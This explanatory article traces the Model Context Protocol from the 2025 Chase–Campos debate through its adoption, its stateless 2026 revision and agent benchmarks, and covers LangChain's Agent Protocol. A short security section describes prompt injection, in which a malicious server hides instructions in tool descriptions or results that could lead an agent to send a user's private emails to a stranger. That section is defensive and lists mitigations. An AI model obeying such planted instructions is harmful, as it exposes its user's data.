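# Harrison Chase on the Model Context Protocol and standards for AI agents

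## MCP and what Chase and Campos disagreed about in 2025

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. By late 2026 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all supported it, and people used it to let language models read calendars, search company documents or edit design files. In early 2025, though, professional AI software developers disagreed about whether it would last.

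Harrison Chase is the chief executive of LangChain, which publishes open-source software for building applications on top of language models. Nuno Campos led the work on LangGraph, the company's library for building agents. (An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in a loop, sees their results and continues until the task is done.) Chase's *MCP* (2025), which LangChain published on 8 March 2025, presents a debate between the two men and ends with a Twitter poll asking readers whether MCP was a flash in the pan or a future standard. Chase, initially a sceptic, defended the protocol. Campos thought the excitement far exceeded anything people had built.

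### How a tool reaches a model

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it check the weather, a programmer has to write code that fetches a forecast and give the model a way to trigger that code. The model does this with a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, which the surrounding program carries out.

The software company CodeLink gives a worked example with two weather tools in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program. The first, get_alerts, takes the two-letter code of a US state, and the second, get_forecast, takes a latitude and a longitude. If a user asks whether it will rain in Sacramento tomorrow, the application sends the question to the model along with the list of tools. The model picks get_forecast and writes a call with Sacramento's coordinates. The application passes the call to the tool, which fetches the data from the US weather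 service. The application then adds the result to the conversation, and the model answers the question or makes another call if it needs more information.

None of this requires MCP. A programmer writing an agent can put the weather function directly in the agent's code, and LangChain had supported that for years. It is harder to add a tool to an agent that somebody else wrote. Users of Claude Desktop, for example, cannot edit the agent's code, and neither can users of Cursor and Windsurf, two code editors with built-in agents.

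MCP gets around this by splitting the work between two programs. An MCP server offers tools, data or prompts. An MCP client is the part of the AI application that connects to a server and passes on the model's tool calls. Under the Model Context Protocol (2024) specification, the version in force when Chase and Campos had their argument, the steps run as follows:

1. The client sends the server a request called tools/list.
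2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes.
3. The application shows these to the model together with the user's question.
4. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends the server a tools/call request with the name and the arguments.
5. The server does the work and returns a result, which the application hands to the model. If the outside service failed, the error comes back inside the result.

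The specification also recommends that applications ask the user to confirm operations, so that a person can refuse a call. Step 2 matters most for the debate because the agent receives a new tool's description while it is running, so nobody has to change the agent's code.

David Soria Parra, who created MCP at Anthropic with Justin Spahr-Summers, got the idea out of annoyance. He recalls in Soria Parra and Li (2025), *MCP Co-Creator on the Next Wave of LLM Innovation*, that he kept copying text by hand between Claude Desktop and his code editor, and that he could not personally build every colleague's favourite integration. He recognised the familiar problem that connectors multiply when each pair of application and service needs its own. Ten applications and a hundred services would need a thousand connectors. With a shared protocol, each application implements the client side once and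 each service implements the server side once, for a total of 110 implementations.

In early 2025, users still needed to be comfortable with a terminal to add a server. To follow the Model Context Protocol project's guide for Claude Desktop, the user installs Node.js (software for running JavaScript programs), opens a configuration file, pastes in text naming the command that starts the server and the folders it is allowed to access, and restarts the application. The server runs on the user's computer.

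### Whom MCP is for

Chase argued that MCP is useful for adding tools to an agent you do not control. A Cursor user who wants a tool that Cursor lacks cannot change its code, so the agent needs some protocol to call the tool. He thought the same applied to some people who build agents. Many companies wanted subject experts to be able to make agents whatever their technical skill. Chase expected that these experts would rarely want or be able to edit an agent's logic, but would want to choose its tools.

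Campos did not dispute that MCP could connect tools to agents, but he argued that agents usually had to be adapted to use them. In nearly every production agent he had seen, developers had to tailor the system message (the standing instructions the model receives) to the available tools, and sometimes change other parts of the architecture too. Replacing a bad web search tool with a good one would work, but he did not count that as a real use. He found it more exciting to give Cursor an ability its makers had never thought of, but said this would fail most of the time. Chase replied that an agent could be useful without being 99% reliable, that good MCP servers would come with better tool descriptions than a user would write in a hurry, and that models would improve. Campos answered with LangChain's own tests, in which models failed to call the right tool about half the time. He added that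 users' expectations would rise as models improved, and that only a team that owned the interface, prompts, architecture and tools could hope to meet them.

Chase and Campos were partly arguing about different questions. Campos was comparing an agent with tools added afterward to one that a good team had built around those tools. Chase said he thought this was the wrong comparison, because nobody would ever build such a polished agent for most of the things he wanted to connect, and the choice was between a mediocre agent and none.

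His model for this was Zapier, a service that lets people link web applications without programming, for example so that an email adds a row to a spreadsheet. People might want any number of workflows, and no company will build a product for each. Two months later Soria Parra and Yoko Li, of the investment firm a16z, made much the same case with examples. A YouTuber who does reverse engineering had used Claude and MCP to help take files apart, and Soria Parra said nobody would ever build a reverse-engineering tool into their own desktop application. Li had made a tool that let her code editor's agent text her husband to explain why she was late for dinner. Soria Parra also described the protocol's purpose much as Chase did, saying that it lets people outside the original development team extend an AI application.

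Campos accepted the Zapier analogy only as an upper bound on what MCP could become. He had good evidence from LangChain, which had maintained a library of 500 tools for two years. The tools all followed one interface, worked with any model and were interchangeable, but he had seldom seen anyone use them in production. He asked what MCP added, and objected that it required running servers in a terminal and worked only with desktop applications.

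Chase answered that LangChain's tools served developers, while MCP served people who could not develop the agent at all, a much larger group. He conceded that there was "zero chance" he would use MCP if he were writing an agent for a particular task himself. He also agreed that the current way of installing servers was bad, but predicted that people would be able to install MCP tools with one click and use them in web applications.

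I think the distinction Chase drew is sounder than the use he made of it.

A LangChain tool is code that a programmer imports into a program, while an MCP server is a separate program that answers messages from any client. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, pointed to this difference in the same weeks when explaining why MCP was beating its rivals, many of which worked only as packages inside other code. The neglect of the 500 tools is therefore evidence about developers, who can write their own tools and often prefer to, but only weak evidence about Cursor's users, who could not import the tools.

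Campos also argued that if MCP became as easy to use as Chase imagined, it would resemble OpenAI's Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can set up with their own instructions and connections, and those were not very popular either. Chase thought the closer parallel was Plugins, OpenAI's earlier scheme for letting ChatGPT call outside services. He admitted that Plugins had not succeeded and that he could hardly remember using them, but said that MCP already had a far larger ecosystem and that models had become better at using tools. Campos replied that a directory he had found in five seconds listed 893 servers, and suggested that Chase was counting tweets. Chase granted that his Twitter timeline had probably biased him. Neither gave a figure for Plugins, so the exchange did not settle whether MCP's ecosystem was larger.

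A third difference, which neither man raised, was that plugins and Custom GPTs worked only inside ChatGPT. Li could write one MCP server for sending email and use it in Cursor, Claude Desktop and Goose, an agent from the payments company Block. That advantage was limited in early March 2025 because ChatGPT did not support MCP.

### How the forecasts turned out

That limit began to disappear within three weeks. On 26 March 2025 OpenAI announced that developers could connect MCP servers to agents built with its Agents SDK, and that support in the ChatGPT desktop app was coming. Willison (2025) reproduces the post. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) found the move notable partly because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded startup rival.

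Chase's two predictions about convenience came true by the end of June. On 1 May Anthropic added support for remote MCP servers to Claude on the web; until then Claude had supported only local servers in the desktop application. In June Anthropic replaced the configuration file with an install button for servers packaged as desktop extensions. Cursor now has a similar button. Zapier, the company in Chase's analogy, runs its own MCP server, which users can add to Cursor with a click.

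Control of MCP also moved in December 2025, when Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation (2025). The Linux Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the Linux kernel, announced the new body that month. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, Block and OpenAI co-founded it with Anthropic, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were among its backers. MCP's maintainers kept their existing way of making decisions. The donation reduces the risk that competitors run by depending on a protocol that Anthropic started. OpenAI had adopted MCP more than eight months earlier, so the donation cannot explain that decision.

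By then the large companies were building on MCP as well as endorsing it. Anthropic listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that had adopted it. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement of July 2026, a Microsoft vice president called MCP foundational to Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. In the same announcement, a Google Cloud engineer promised to use the new version across Google's developer tools.

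Several organisations publish figures on how far MCP has spread. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count downloads of the official SDKs, the libraries programmers use to write clients and servers. Gupta (2025), in *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, keeps a monthly tracker, which he last updated in November 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives the size of Claude's connector directory, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) covers ChatGPT.

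| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDK downloads in a month | over 90 million (November 2025) | over 700 million (November 2026) | Soria Parra and Delimarsky |
| Servers listed | 893 in one directory (March 2025) | 64,935 in the official registry (November 2026) | Chase; Gupta |
| Connectors in Claude's directory | over 75 (December 2025) | over 950 (July 2026) | Anthropic; Anthropic |
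| Tool calls by ChatGPT users | January 2026 level | 98 times that level (August 2026) | Agentic AI Foundation |

These figures favour Chase by a wide margin on the question in the poll, but they are less informative about how much people rely on MCP. A download is one machine fetching a library, and automated systems that build and test software may fetch the same library many times a day. Gupta's tracker shows about 330 million downloads of the Python SDK in August 2026, 230 million in September and 292 million in October. It is unlikely that almost a third of the SDK's users gave up MCP in September and that most of them returned a month later. The server count is also a weak measure of use, because publishers can list servers that nobody uses. A quarter of the 64,935 entries first appeared in October 2026.

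Tool calls are closer to real use. But the Foundation gives the ChatGPT figure only as a multiple, without the number of calls in January, and the growth came while OpenAI was adding ways for users to find connected tools. One request can also set off several calls. An agent asked to help prepare for a meeting may search a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive. Absolute numbers exist for some smaller services, such as Resend, which provides email for developers and passed a million MCP calls in a month. At Honeycomb, whose product monitors software, agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries. Anthropic reports that millions of people use the servers in Claude's directory every day, which is probably the best evidence for Chase's view that MCP would reach people who do not program.

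The long tail Chase described is harder to measure. Soria Parra and Delimarsky give examples of it, including a server that lets a musician looking after a baby work on a track in Ableton Live by voice, and a small desk robot that is itself an MCP server. The published totals do not separate projects like these from the connectors for Slack or Google Drive, so they do not show whether Chase was right about where most of the value would lie.

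These counts also don't show whether the calls did what the user wanted, which was Campos's main worry. The Agentic AI Foundation acknowledges that usage figures cannot show where calls fail, and in its account of a discussion among MCP's maintainers, it describes implementation quality as a main issue. Some companies have also moved away from MCP. Arcade, a vendor with an interest in MCP's success, reports that Perplexity's chief technology officer, Denis Yarats, said the company was moving from MCP to ordinary APIs and command-line tools.

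### LangChain adopts MCP for developers

Chase underestimated who would want the protocol. On 3 September 2026, LangChain moved its MCP support from a separate add-on into its main package, as Runkle announced in *MCP in LangChain* (2026). Runkle calls MCP the most popular way to connect agents to tools. Her instructions are for programmers writing their own agents in Python. The programmer gives the address of an MCP server, gets its list of tools, and passes that list and a choice of model to the function that creates the agent. The tools then behave like any other LangChain tools.

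That programmer controls the agent completely, and Chase had seen no use for MCP in that situation. The first sign that he had defined MCP's uses too narrowly came early, when OpenAI first supported it in a toolkit for developers. Runkle's announcement shows what LangChain's customers want, but not what Chase would choose for an agent of his own.

This is probably because a developer who controls the agent often does not control the service it connects to. One of Runkle's examples connects an agent to a billing server and a documentation server, each with its own login. If the people who run the billing system already maintain an MCP server, the agent's developer can use it instead of writing another connector. This is the multiplication problem Soria Parra described, which arises whenever different people own the agent and the tool, whether or not the person connecting them can program.

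It also partly weakens Campos's objection. He had argued that an agent needs to be tailored to its tools, and a Cursor user who adds a server can do little of that. But a developer using LangChain can take the tools from an MCP server, drop the ones the agent does not need, and write the system message to suit the rest.

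## What Campos said MCP had to fix, and what has changed

Late in the debate, Campos said that to be more than "a footnote in the history of AI", MCP had to become less complicated, easier to implement and usable on an ordinary web server. It also had to make up for the quality lost when a user plugs tools into an agent that knows nothing about them.

Campos was wrong that MCP had to fix these faults to be adopted, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it while most of them remained. The list is much more accurate as a description of the protocol's faults. On 28 July 2026 the maintainers released a revision that addressed much of Campos's criticism of complexity, implementation and servers. The loss of quality depends more on language models than on the protocol, and the evidence on it is mixed.

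### How a session tied a client to one server

An MCP server on a user's own computer usually serves one client. A company that offers a server over the internet often runs several identical copies behind a load balancer, a program that passes each request to one of the copies. This works best when any copy can answer any request, and MCP made that difficult.

Under the revision of November 2025, the last before the change, a client had to send a message called initialize before it could call a tool on a remote server. The message gave the client's name, the protocol version and the optional features it supported. The server typically replied with a session ID, which the client had to attach to every later request, and kept a record of the session in memory. Only the copy of the server that had issued the ID recognised it, so operators running several copies had to make the load balancer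 send all of a client's requests to the same one, or maintain a store of sessions that all the copies could read. The Model Context Protocol proposal to abolish the initialize step notes that if a copy failed, its sessions were lost and the clients had to start again.

Servers did not have to use sessions. Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the protocol required the initialize message but let the server decide whether to issue a session ID. Supabase, which hosts databases, ran its MCP server without sessions, but this made it hard for its tools to stop and ask the user a question. So developers could already get part of what Campos wanted if they gave up some features.

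Sessions were also unreliable for storing data between calls. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, gives the example of a server that keeps a shopping cart in the session. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, so the cart would be gone by the next call. Most desktop applications kept one session open while they were running, so all of a user's conversations would share a cart. Alexander also reports that 90% of 1,000 open-source servers surveyed did not use the session ID in their own code. Many of these were probably local servers, which never had session IDs, but the survey still suggests that few developers would miss session IDs.

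### One request under the new revision

The Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate announcement compares the two versions using a call to a tool named search with the query "otters". In the old version, the client needed the initialize exchange and then a second request carrying the session ID. In the new one, it sends one request. The headers, which are short labels that web infrastructure can read without opening the message, give the protocol version, the method tools/call and the tool name search. The body contains the query and the client's name, version and supported features. The request doesn't refer to an earlier one, so any copy of the server can answer it.

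A server can still keep information between calls. In Alexander's example, a tool called create_basket returns an identifier, which the model includes in each call to add_item. This is more flexible than a session because an agent that hands shopping research to several subagents can give them all the same basket while each opens its own browser. But this approach relies on the model copying identifiers correctly and the client keeping them when it shortens a long conversation. Jones (2026), in *MCP Is Growing Up*, warns that tool authors now have to limit what an identifier permits and decide when it expires.

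Clients can also reuse a server's list of tools for as long as the server allows. Before, the list could differ between sessions, so a careful client had to fetch it again for each session.

### One question to the user

Campos also objected to two-way communication, in which a server can send requests to the client as well as answer them. One use of this was elicitation, where a tool asks the user for a confirmation or a missing detail during a call. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman, 2026) describes how this could go wrong on a server with several copies. Copy A received the tool call, sent its question over a connection, and held the connection open while it waited. The client sent the user's answer as a separate request, which the load balancer might deliver to copy B. Copy A could then get the answer only if the operator had set up shared storage. Copy A also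 had to stay in memory until the user replied, which might take days or never happen.

Under the new revision the question comes back as an ordinary reply. For a tool that is about to delete files, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The client sends the tool call.
2. The server replies with a result of type input_required. This contains the question "Delete 3 files?", the form the answer should take (yes or no), and a block of text recording where the work had got to. The original request is now over.
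3. The client shows the user the question.
4. The client sends the tool call again with a new request number, the user's answer and the unchanged block of text.
5. Whichever copy receives this second call has everything it needs, so it deletes the files and returns the final result.

The block of text passes through the client, which could tamper with it. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* specification therefore tells servers to treat the text as if an attacker had written it, and to check a cryptographic signature or similar protection wherever the text affects what someone is allowed to do.

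LangChain's new MCP support uses the same pattern to pause an agent. In Runkle's example, a user asks for a table for four without giving a date. The run stops, someone supplies the date, and the run continues.

### What became of each complaint

The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog makes it possible to go through Campos's complaints one by one.

| Campos's complaint | Position since July 2026 |
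|---|---|
| A tool protocol should not also serve model completions | Sampling still works, but new software should not adopt it |
| It should not also serve prompts | Prompts remain |
| Receiving logs is no reason for two-way communication | Logging still works, but new software should not adopt it; clients now set the level of detail in each request |
| Servers should not need to send requests to clients | Servers put their questions in a reply, and the client retries; clients can still subscribe to notices of changes |
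| The protocol should be stateless | The initialize step and sessions are gone |
| Authentication is hard to solve across many servers | The rules are stricter, and the work remains |

Sampling lets a server request a completion from the client's language model. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal to deprecate it, few clients supported sampling, although it dated from the first release. A correct implementation needed human approval, security checks and a way to choose the model, and a server could call a model provider directly instead. The proposal also covers logging, for which programmers already had better tools outside the protocol. Both features will keep working for at least twelve months, and removing them will take a separate decision.

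Jones, who calls sampling one of her favourite features, welcomes the narrower protocol but points out that it makes servers less portable. A server that uses the client's model works with whatever model the user has, while one that calls a provider directly needs its own account with that provider.

The maintainers count prompts among the core parts of MCP, along with tools and resources. Chase had given a good reason to keep them. A server can use prompts to supply instructions for its tools, and an agent that somebody else built would otherwise lack those instructions. Dropping prompts would have made MCP simpler but worsened the quality problem Campos raised.

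For authentication, clients must now check which authorization server sent a login response before using it, and must not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another. The risk of confusing servers is greater in MCP than in many systems because one client often connects to many servers. According to the Model Context Protocol release announcement, developers spend most of their integration time on authorization, so Campos was right to expect trouble there.

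Whether MCP has become easier to implement depends on the developer. Converting an old server let Vaswani remove the code for creating, finding and deleting sessions. But two versions of the protocol are now in use, and software that has to work with both still needs some of the old code. LangChain handles both versions through a library called FastMCP, which tries the new one first and falls back to the old one. The project has also added optional extensions for long-running tasks and for interactive screens inside AI applications. Developers who only want to offer a few tools can ignore these extensions, so the core protocol is simpler, though MCP as a whole has not clearly become smaller.

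The maintainers attribute the change to how people now use MCP. In *Exploring the Future of MCP Transports*, Van Gent and Smith (2025) write that many early users ran servers on their own machines. By December 2025 some companies were handling millions of requests a day, and connections that depended on earlier messages had become a bottleneck. Van Gent works at Google Cloud and Smith at Hugging Face, and Google says it co-founded the working group behind the revision with Hugging Face and other companies. Many developers had also asked for a stateless protocol. Campos saw the problem more than sixteen months before the release, but there is no evidence that he influenced the solution.

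### Whether models use added tools well

Campos claimed that models failed to call the right tool about half the time, even in agents whose prompts and architecture LangChain had designed for those tools. An agent with tools added by a user should do worse.

Campos did not name the benchmark behind his figure. A month earlier, LangChain's *Benchmarking Single Agent Performance* (2025) had tested an assistant that answered the company's email on 30 customer support tasks and 30 scheduling tasks. In one support task, a customer asked for three more deployments of a product, and the agent had to look up the customer, set the new number and send a suitable reply. It passed only if it made the expected tool calls in the expected order and a language model judged the email acceptable. The team ran each task three times with each of five models.

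With only the relevant instructions and tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini passed 83% of the support runs, o1 passed 77% and Llama 3.3 70B passed 21%. On scheduling, o1 passed 71% and o3-mini 68%, while Llama failed every run because it never called the tool that sends the email. The team then added instructions and tools for unrelated domains, such as human resources and legal compliance. GPT-4o's pass rate on scheduling fell to 2% when the agent covered seven domains. o1's pass rate held steady on the same tasks, but o3-mini's dropped quickly.

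These results suggest a risk in adding more and more MCP servers to an agent, but the team always added instructions and tools together, so it is unclear how much harm the extra tools did by themselves. The results do not establish Campos's figure, because the best models passed well over half the runs when they had few tools. The agent was also generic, and a run could fail because of the email alone.

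Later benchmarks use real MCP servers. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has 231 tasks for 11 servers, including Google Maps, GitHub and the 3D design program Blender. GPT-5 did best, completing 43.72%. The researchers had removed tasks that models could solve consistently, so the low score partly reflects their choice of tasks. Two findings still support Campos. Models were often unfamiliar with the correct way to use a particular server's tools. Cursor also did no better than a generic agent, so its makers' work on it apparently did not help much with tools they had not planned for.

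Models have improved a lot since then. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 1,000 tasks using 36 real servers. Each task takes three to six tool calls, and the model is given 10 to 25 tools, including plausible wrong ones. A model passes a task if its final answer earns at least 75% of the credit for a list of facts. In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 62.3% of the tasks.

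Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, changed the scoring and the limits on tool calls in April and rescored every model. Opus 4.5 scores 69.8% under the new method. By October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had reached 88.1% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 87.2%. These results are strong evidence for Chase's view because Scale AI gives the models no special system message, so they are much like a generic agent to which a user has added a few servers.

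Agents look weaker when they have to succeed every time. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks across 121 servers, and counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded in all three attempts. The best model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved 51.2%. The average across all models fell from 39% for tasks that needed one or two tools in sequence to 13% for tasks that needed five or more. The researchers did not test the strongest models from Anthropic or OpenAI, and their scoring rejects some valid solutions, so the 51% isn't directly comparable with Scale AI's 88%. The drop on longer tasks is relevant to Campos's point about users' rising expectations, because people are likely to give longer jobs to agents that handle short ones well.

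Personal applications, which Chase had mentioned as a good use for MCP, may be harder than the tasks in MCP-Atlas. *MCP-Persona* (2026) simulates such applications, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an accuracy below 50%. That result is already dated, because several newer models have far outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas.

Chase hoped for good tool descriptions, though he said only that good servers would have them. Kamiński and colleagues cite a study that found at least one flaw in 97% of the MCP tool descriptions it examined. A single small flaw may do little harm, but users can't assume that a typical server has good descriptions.

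None of these benchmarks directly measures the loss that Campos described. Measuring it would require running the same model with the same tools in two agents, one of them built around those tools. An 88% pass rate shows that a generic agent can now be useful, as Chase claimed, but a tailored agent might still do better.

### Loading tools only when needed

An agent with many MCP servers can give its model hundreds of tool descriptions before the user has asked for anything. These descriptions take up space in the model's context and give the model more chances to choose the wrong tool. Some agents instead search a catalogue and load only the tools that suit the task.

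The search can fail too. Kamiński and colleagues found that models' accuracy was 16 to 23 points lower when they had to find the tools they needed in a catalogue of 1,168 than when they were given a short list that already contained the right ones. A user with many servers has no such list. The result shows how hard it is to find the right tool, but not whether searching works better than giving the model all 1,168 descriptions.

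### The security of added tools

Chase and Campos discussed security only as a matter of authentication. Authentication can establish who is calling a server, but an authenticated server may still be malicious. The model reads a tool's description and results as text, and whoever controls the server can hide instructions in either, an attack called prompt injection. If the agent can also read the user's email, the hidden instructions might lead it to send the user's private emails to a stranger.

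The maintainers gave prompt injection and data theft as reasons for deprecating sampling, which lets a server send text to the client's model. Ordinary tools still carry these risks. Users can reduce them by adding only servers they have reason to trust and giving each one as little access as possible. They can also have the client ask for approval before it deletes, sends or buys anything. Elicitation can't replace that approval, because a malicious server can choose not to ask.

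## LangChain's Agent Protocol for running agents

On 19 November 2024, the same month that Anthropic released MCP, LangChain published Agent Protocol, a specification of the web requests a program can send to start an agent, follow its work and stop it. The protocol is meant to let a program use an agent that somebody else wrote, whereas MCP lets an agent use somebody else's tools.

Gola (2024), in *Agent Protocol*, gave LangChain's reasons. The company wanted LangGraph agents to work with all other agents, but most developers who did not use LangGraph had written their own software, and others used frameworks such as AutoGen, CrewAI and LlamaIndex. As a result, most agents accepted different requests. A company with a research agent built in CrewAI and a support agent built in LangGraph would need separate code to call each one. If both agents accepted the same requests, one set of code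 would do. (An older project for controlling agents is also called Agent Protocol, but it is unrelated.)

The two protocols can work together. A company's website might use Agent Protocol to start a scheduling agent, which then uses MCP to read a calendar.

### Runs, threads and the store

Agent Protocol is built around runs, threads, and a store for long-term memory. A run is one execution of an agent, and a thread is a saved series of runs. In a customer support chat, the agent's work on each message is a run and the whole conversation is a thread. If the agent needs to remember the customer's preferences next month, it saves them in the store.

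Some jobs don't need a lasting thread. The README of LangChain's *Agent Protocol* gives the example of asking for the fastest route to the airport. The program sends one request and waits for the answer, and the server then deletes the temporary thread.

Each item in the store has a key and a namespace, which works like a folder. The README's example saves a profile of a customer named Jane Doe in the namespace user_profiles. Programs outside the agent can also read and change these items, and Chase later came to think this outside access to an agent's memory was important.

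A program can also query a server for a list of its agents and the input and output of each one. It needs this information because Agent Protocol doesn't fix the form of an agent's input. One agent may accept a chat message, while another needs a date and a budget. The protocol defines a common format for chat messages, but agents don't have to support it. Developers can therefore start any agent that uses the protocol in the same way, but they still have to learn what input it needs.

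### A conversation in four requests

Version 0.1.6 of the *Agent Protocol* specification sets out the exact requests. In web requests, POST generally submits something and GET fetches something. A conversation with a weather agent could run as follows:

1. The program sends POST /threads. The server creates a thread and returns its ID.
2. The program sends POST /runs with the thread's ID, the agent's ID and the question "Hi there, what's the weather?" The server returns a run ID immediately, with the status "pending", and the agent works in the background.
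3. The program sends GET /runs/{run_id}/wait, with the run's ID in place of the braces. The server replies with the agent's answer once the run has finished.
4. The user asks "And tomorrow?", and the program sends POST /runs again with the same thread ID. The agent starts from the saved state of the thread, so it can tell that the question is about the weather.

The README's version of this example uses different addresses. It starts the run with POST /threads/{thread_id}/runs, which is not in the specification. LangChain's commercial server uses addresses of that form, so the example was probably written for that server. It could fail on a server built strictly from the specification.

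Read literally, the specification mistakenly requires a program to supply a background run's ID, creation time and status when asking the server to create the run. Developers can easily work around this, but an error in such a basic request suggests that few people have built strictly from the document.

### Thread history, cancellation and pauses

A thread keeps its past states as well as the current one. Each step of a run adds a checkpoint, which is a saved state with its own ID. A developer can look up the state from just before the agent made a mistake, correct it and continue from there. The developer can also copy the thread and experiment on the copy.

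Only one run can be active on a thread at a time, according to the April 2025 README preserved on Ecosyste.ms' *Agent Protocol* page. Two runs that changed the same state at once could overwrite each other's work. When a user sends a second message before the agent has answered the first, the server has to refuse the new run, queue it or interrupt the old one. The README says developers should be able to customise this, but the specification's request for creating a run has no field for it.

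A program can cancel a run with either of two settings. "Interrupt" stops the run, while "rollback" also deletes the run and its checkpoints. Neither can reverse what the agent has already done elsewhere, such as sending an email.

Sometimes an agent has to stop and ask a person a question, for example whether it may send an email. Under the basic requests, a run can have the status "interrupted", but the request that creates a run has no field for the person's answer. LangChain's client library sends the answer in an additional field called `command`, as the example in LangChain's *Async subagents* shows.

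LangChain filled this gap in 2026 with additions for streaming (sending output while the agent is still working). When the agent needs an answer, the server sends an `input.requested` event with an ID, and the program replies with an `input.respond` command that carries the same ID.

The additions also standardized streaming. The protocol had always allowed it, but the April 2025 README left the details to each server's developers, so a program that could read one server's stream might not be able to read another's. Under the rules LangChain has since published, a program opens a stream for a thread and chooses what to receive, such as the model's text, tool calls or notices that a run has failed. It can also limit the stream to one subagent. Events can carry sequence numbers, so a program that loses its connection can ask for everything after the last event it received. If the server no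 longer has those events, the program can fetch the current state instead.

### How LangChain uses the protocol

LangChain used Agent Protocol from the start in LangGraph Studio, its program for watching and debugging agents. The earlier desktop version ran only on Macs and put the agent in a separate container, which made it slower to start and harder to debug. The version announced with the protocol runs the agent on a server on the developer's own machine and the interface in a web browser. Studio can connect to any server that implements the protocol.

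LangChain put the protocol to a more demanding use in April 2026, when it added background subagents to Deep Agents, its package for building agents that delegate work. Until then, the main agent had to wait for a subagent to finish before doing anything else. That was acceptable for jobs of a few seconds, but not for research that takes many minutes. Now the main agent can start a research subagent and keep talking to the user while it works.

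The main agent's model does this through ordinary tool calls, which Deep Agents turns into operations on the subagent's server:

| Tool | What it does on the server |
|---|---|
| start_async_task | Creates a thread and starts a run; the thread's ID serves as the task ID |
| check_async_task | Fetches the task's status, and its result if there is one |
| update_async_task | Starts a new run on the same thread, by default interrupting the current one |
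| cancel_async_task | Cancels the run |
| list_async_tasks | Fetches the status of unfinished tasks |

Threads make the third tool useful. If the user decides halfway through that the research should cover only Europe, the researcher gets the new instruction along with everything already in its thread, so it doesn't have to start over.

On the day it announced Agent Protocol, LangChain also published guides to a separate way of combining agents. A LangGraph agent consists of connected steps called nodes, and a node can contain any code, including a complete AutoGen or CrewAI agent. LangGraph runs that agent directly, so the developer needs its code but not a protocol. Agent Protocol is for agents that run on a server, where the caller can only send them requests. The two are easy to confuse because a developer can also put a CrewAI agent in a single node and deploy it on LangChain's commercial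 platform. The platform's server then accepts Agent Protocol requests for the agent, but CrewAI itself has not adopted the protocol.

### Agent Connect Protocol and A2A

LangChain also helped start AGNTCY, an open-source project with much the same aim of connecting agents from different companies. Outshift, an incubator inside Cisco, launched it in March 2025, with LangChain and the AI evaluation company Galileo as core maintainers. AGNTCY's *Agent Connect Protocol* is very similar to Agent Protocol. It also has threads and runs, and a program starts a background run with POST /runs and collects the output with GET /runs/{run_id}/wait. The names of minor settings in AGNTCY's *Building Applications with ACP Threads* also match those in Agent Protocol, so the two designs are almost certainly related.

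Agent Connect Protocol handled pauses better. An agent's description lists the questions the agent may pause to ask and the format of each answer. An email agent, for instance, can declare that it will ask for approval of the subject, body and recipients. The program then resumes the run by sending the answer to the run's address. But AGNTCY's *Workflow Server*, the software for serving such agents, was unfinished. It supported only LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and its documentation marked threads as still under construction for both.

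Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) has a broader purpose. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes it as the standard for communication between agents. Under A2A, an agent publishes a description of itself at a standard web address so other agents can learn what it does. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) points out that LangChain's protocol has no explicit mechanism for this. A program can list the agents on a server, but only if it already has the server's address.

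Agent Protocol gives the calling program more control over an agent's saved state, which it can read, edit and copy. This is convenient for a team that runs its own agents. A company that offers an agent to outsiders probably wouldn't want them to edit its state, and would care more about whether they can find the agent.

LangChain's *Deep Agents v0.5* (2026) explains why the company did not use A2A for background subagents. It calls A2A a strong, technically compatible protocol that already supports long-running tasks. But the subagent feature was still changing, and LangChain wanted a protocol it could change quickly. LangChain also rejected Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to code editors, because at the time it made the client wait for each response and worked only with agents on the same machine.

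LangChain says its commercial server, now called Agent Server, accepts A2A and MCP requests in addition to supporting its own protocol. Through MCP, another agent can call a LangChain agent as if it were a tool. If the LangChain agent pauses to ask a question, a client using the July 2026 revision of MCP can show the question to the user and return the answer. For simple jobs, MCP can therefore do some of what Agent Protocol was designed for.

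### Whether it became a shared standard

A few organisations outside LangChain have implemented Agent Protocol. Glean, which sells AI search and agents for companies, supports part of it. According to Glean's *Agents API Overview*, programs can find and run Glean agents, but the company does not list threads or the store among the parts it implements. The overview promises compatibility with any software that supports the protocol, but a program written strictly to the specification would need changes before it could both find and run Glean's agents. Glean puts the requests for running agents under /agents/runs instead of the specification's /runs, but leaves the requests for finding agents in their usual place.

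Glean also excluded agents that change data in other companies' services, because those actions need the user's confirmation, according to Glean's *Create Run, Stream Output*. Glean's later overview, *Agents API*, describes a newer interface that lets programs answer approval requests and cancel runs. The overview does not mention LangChain's protocol.

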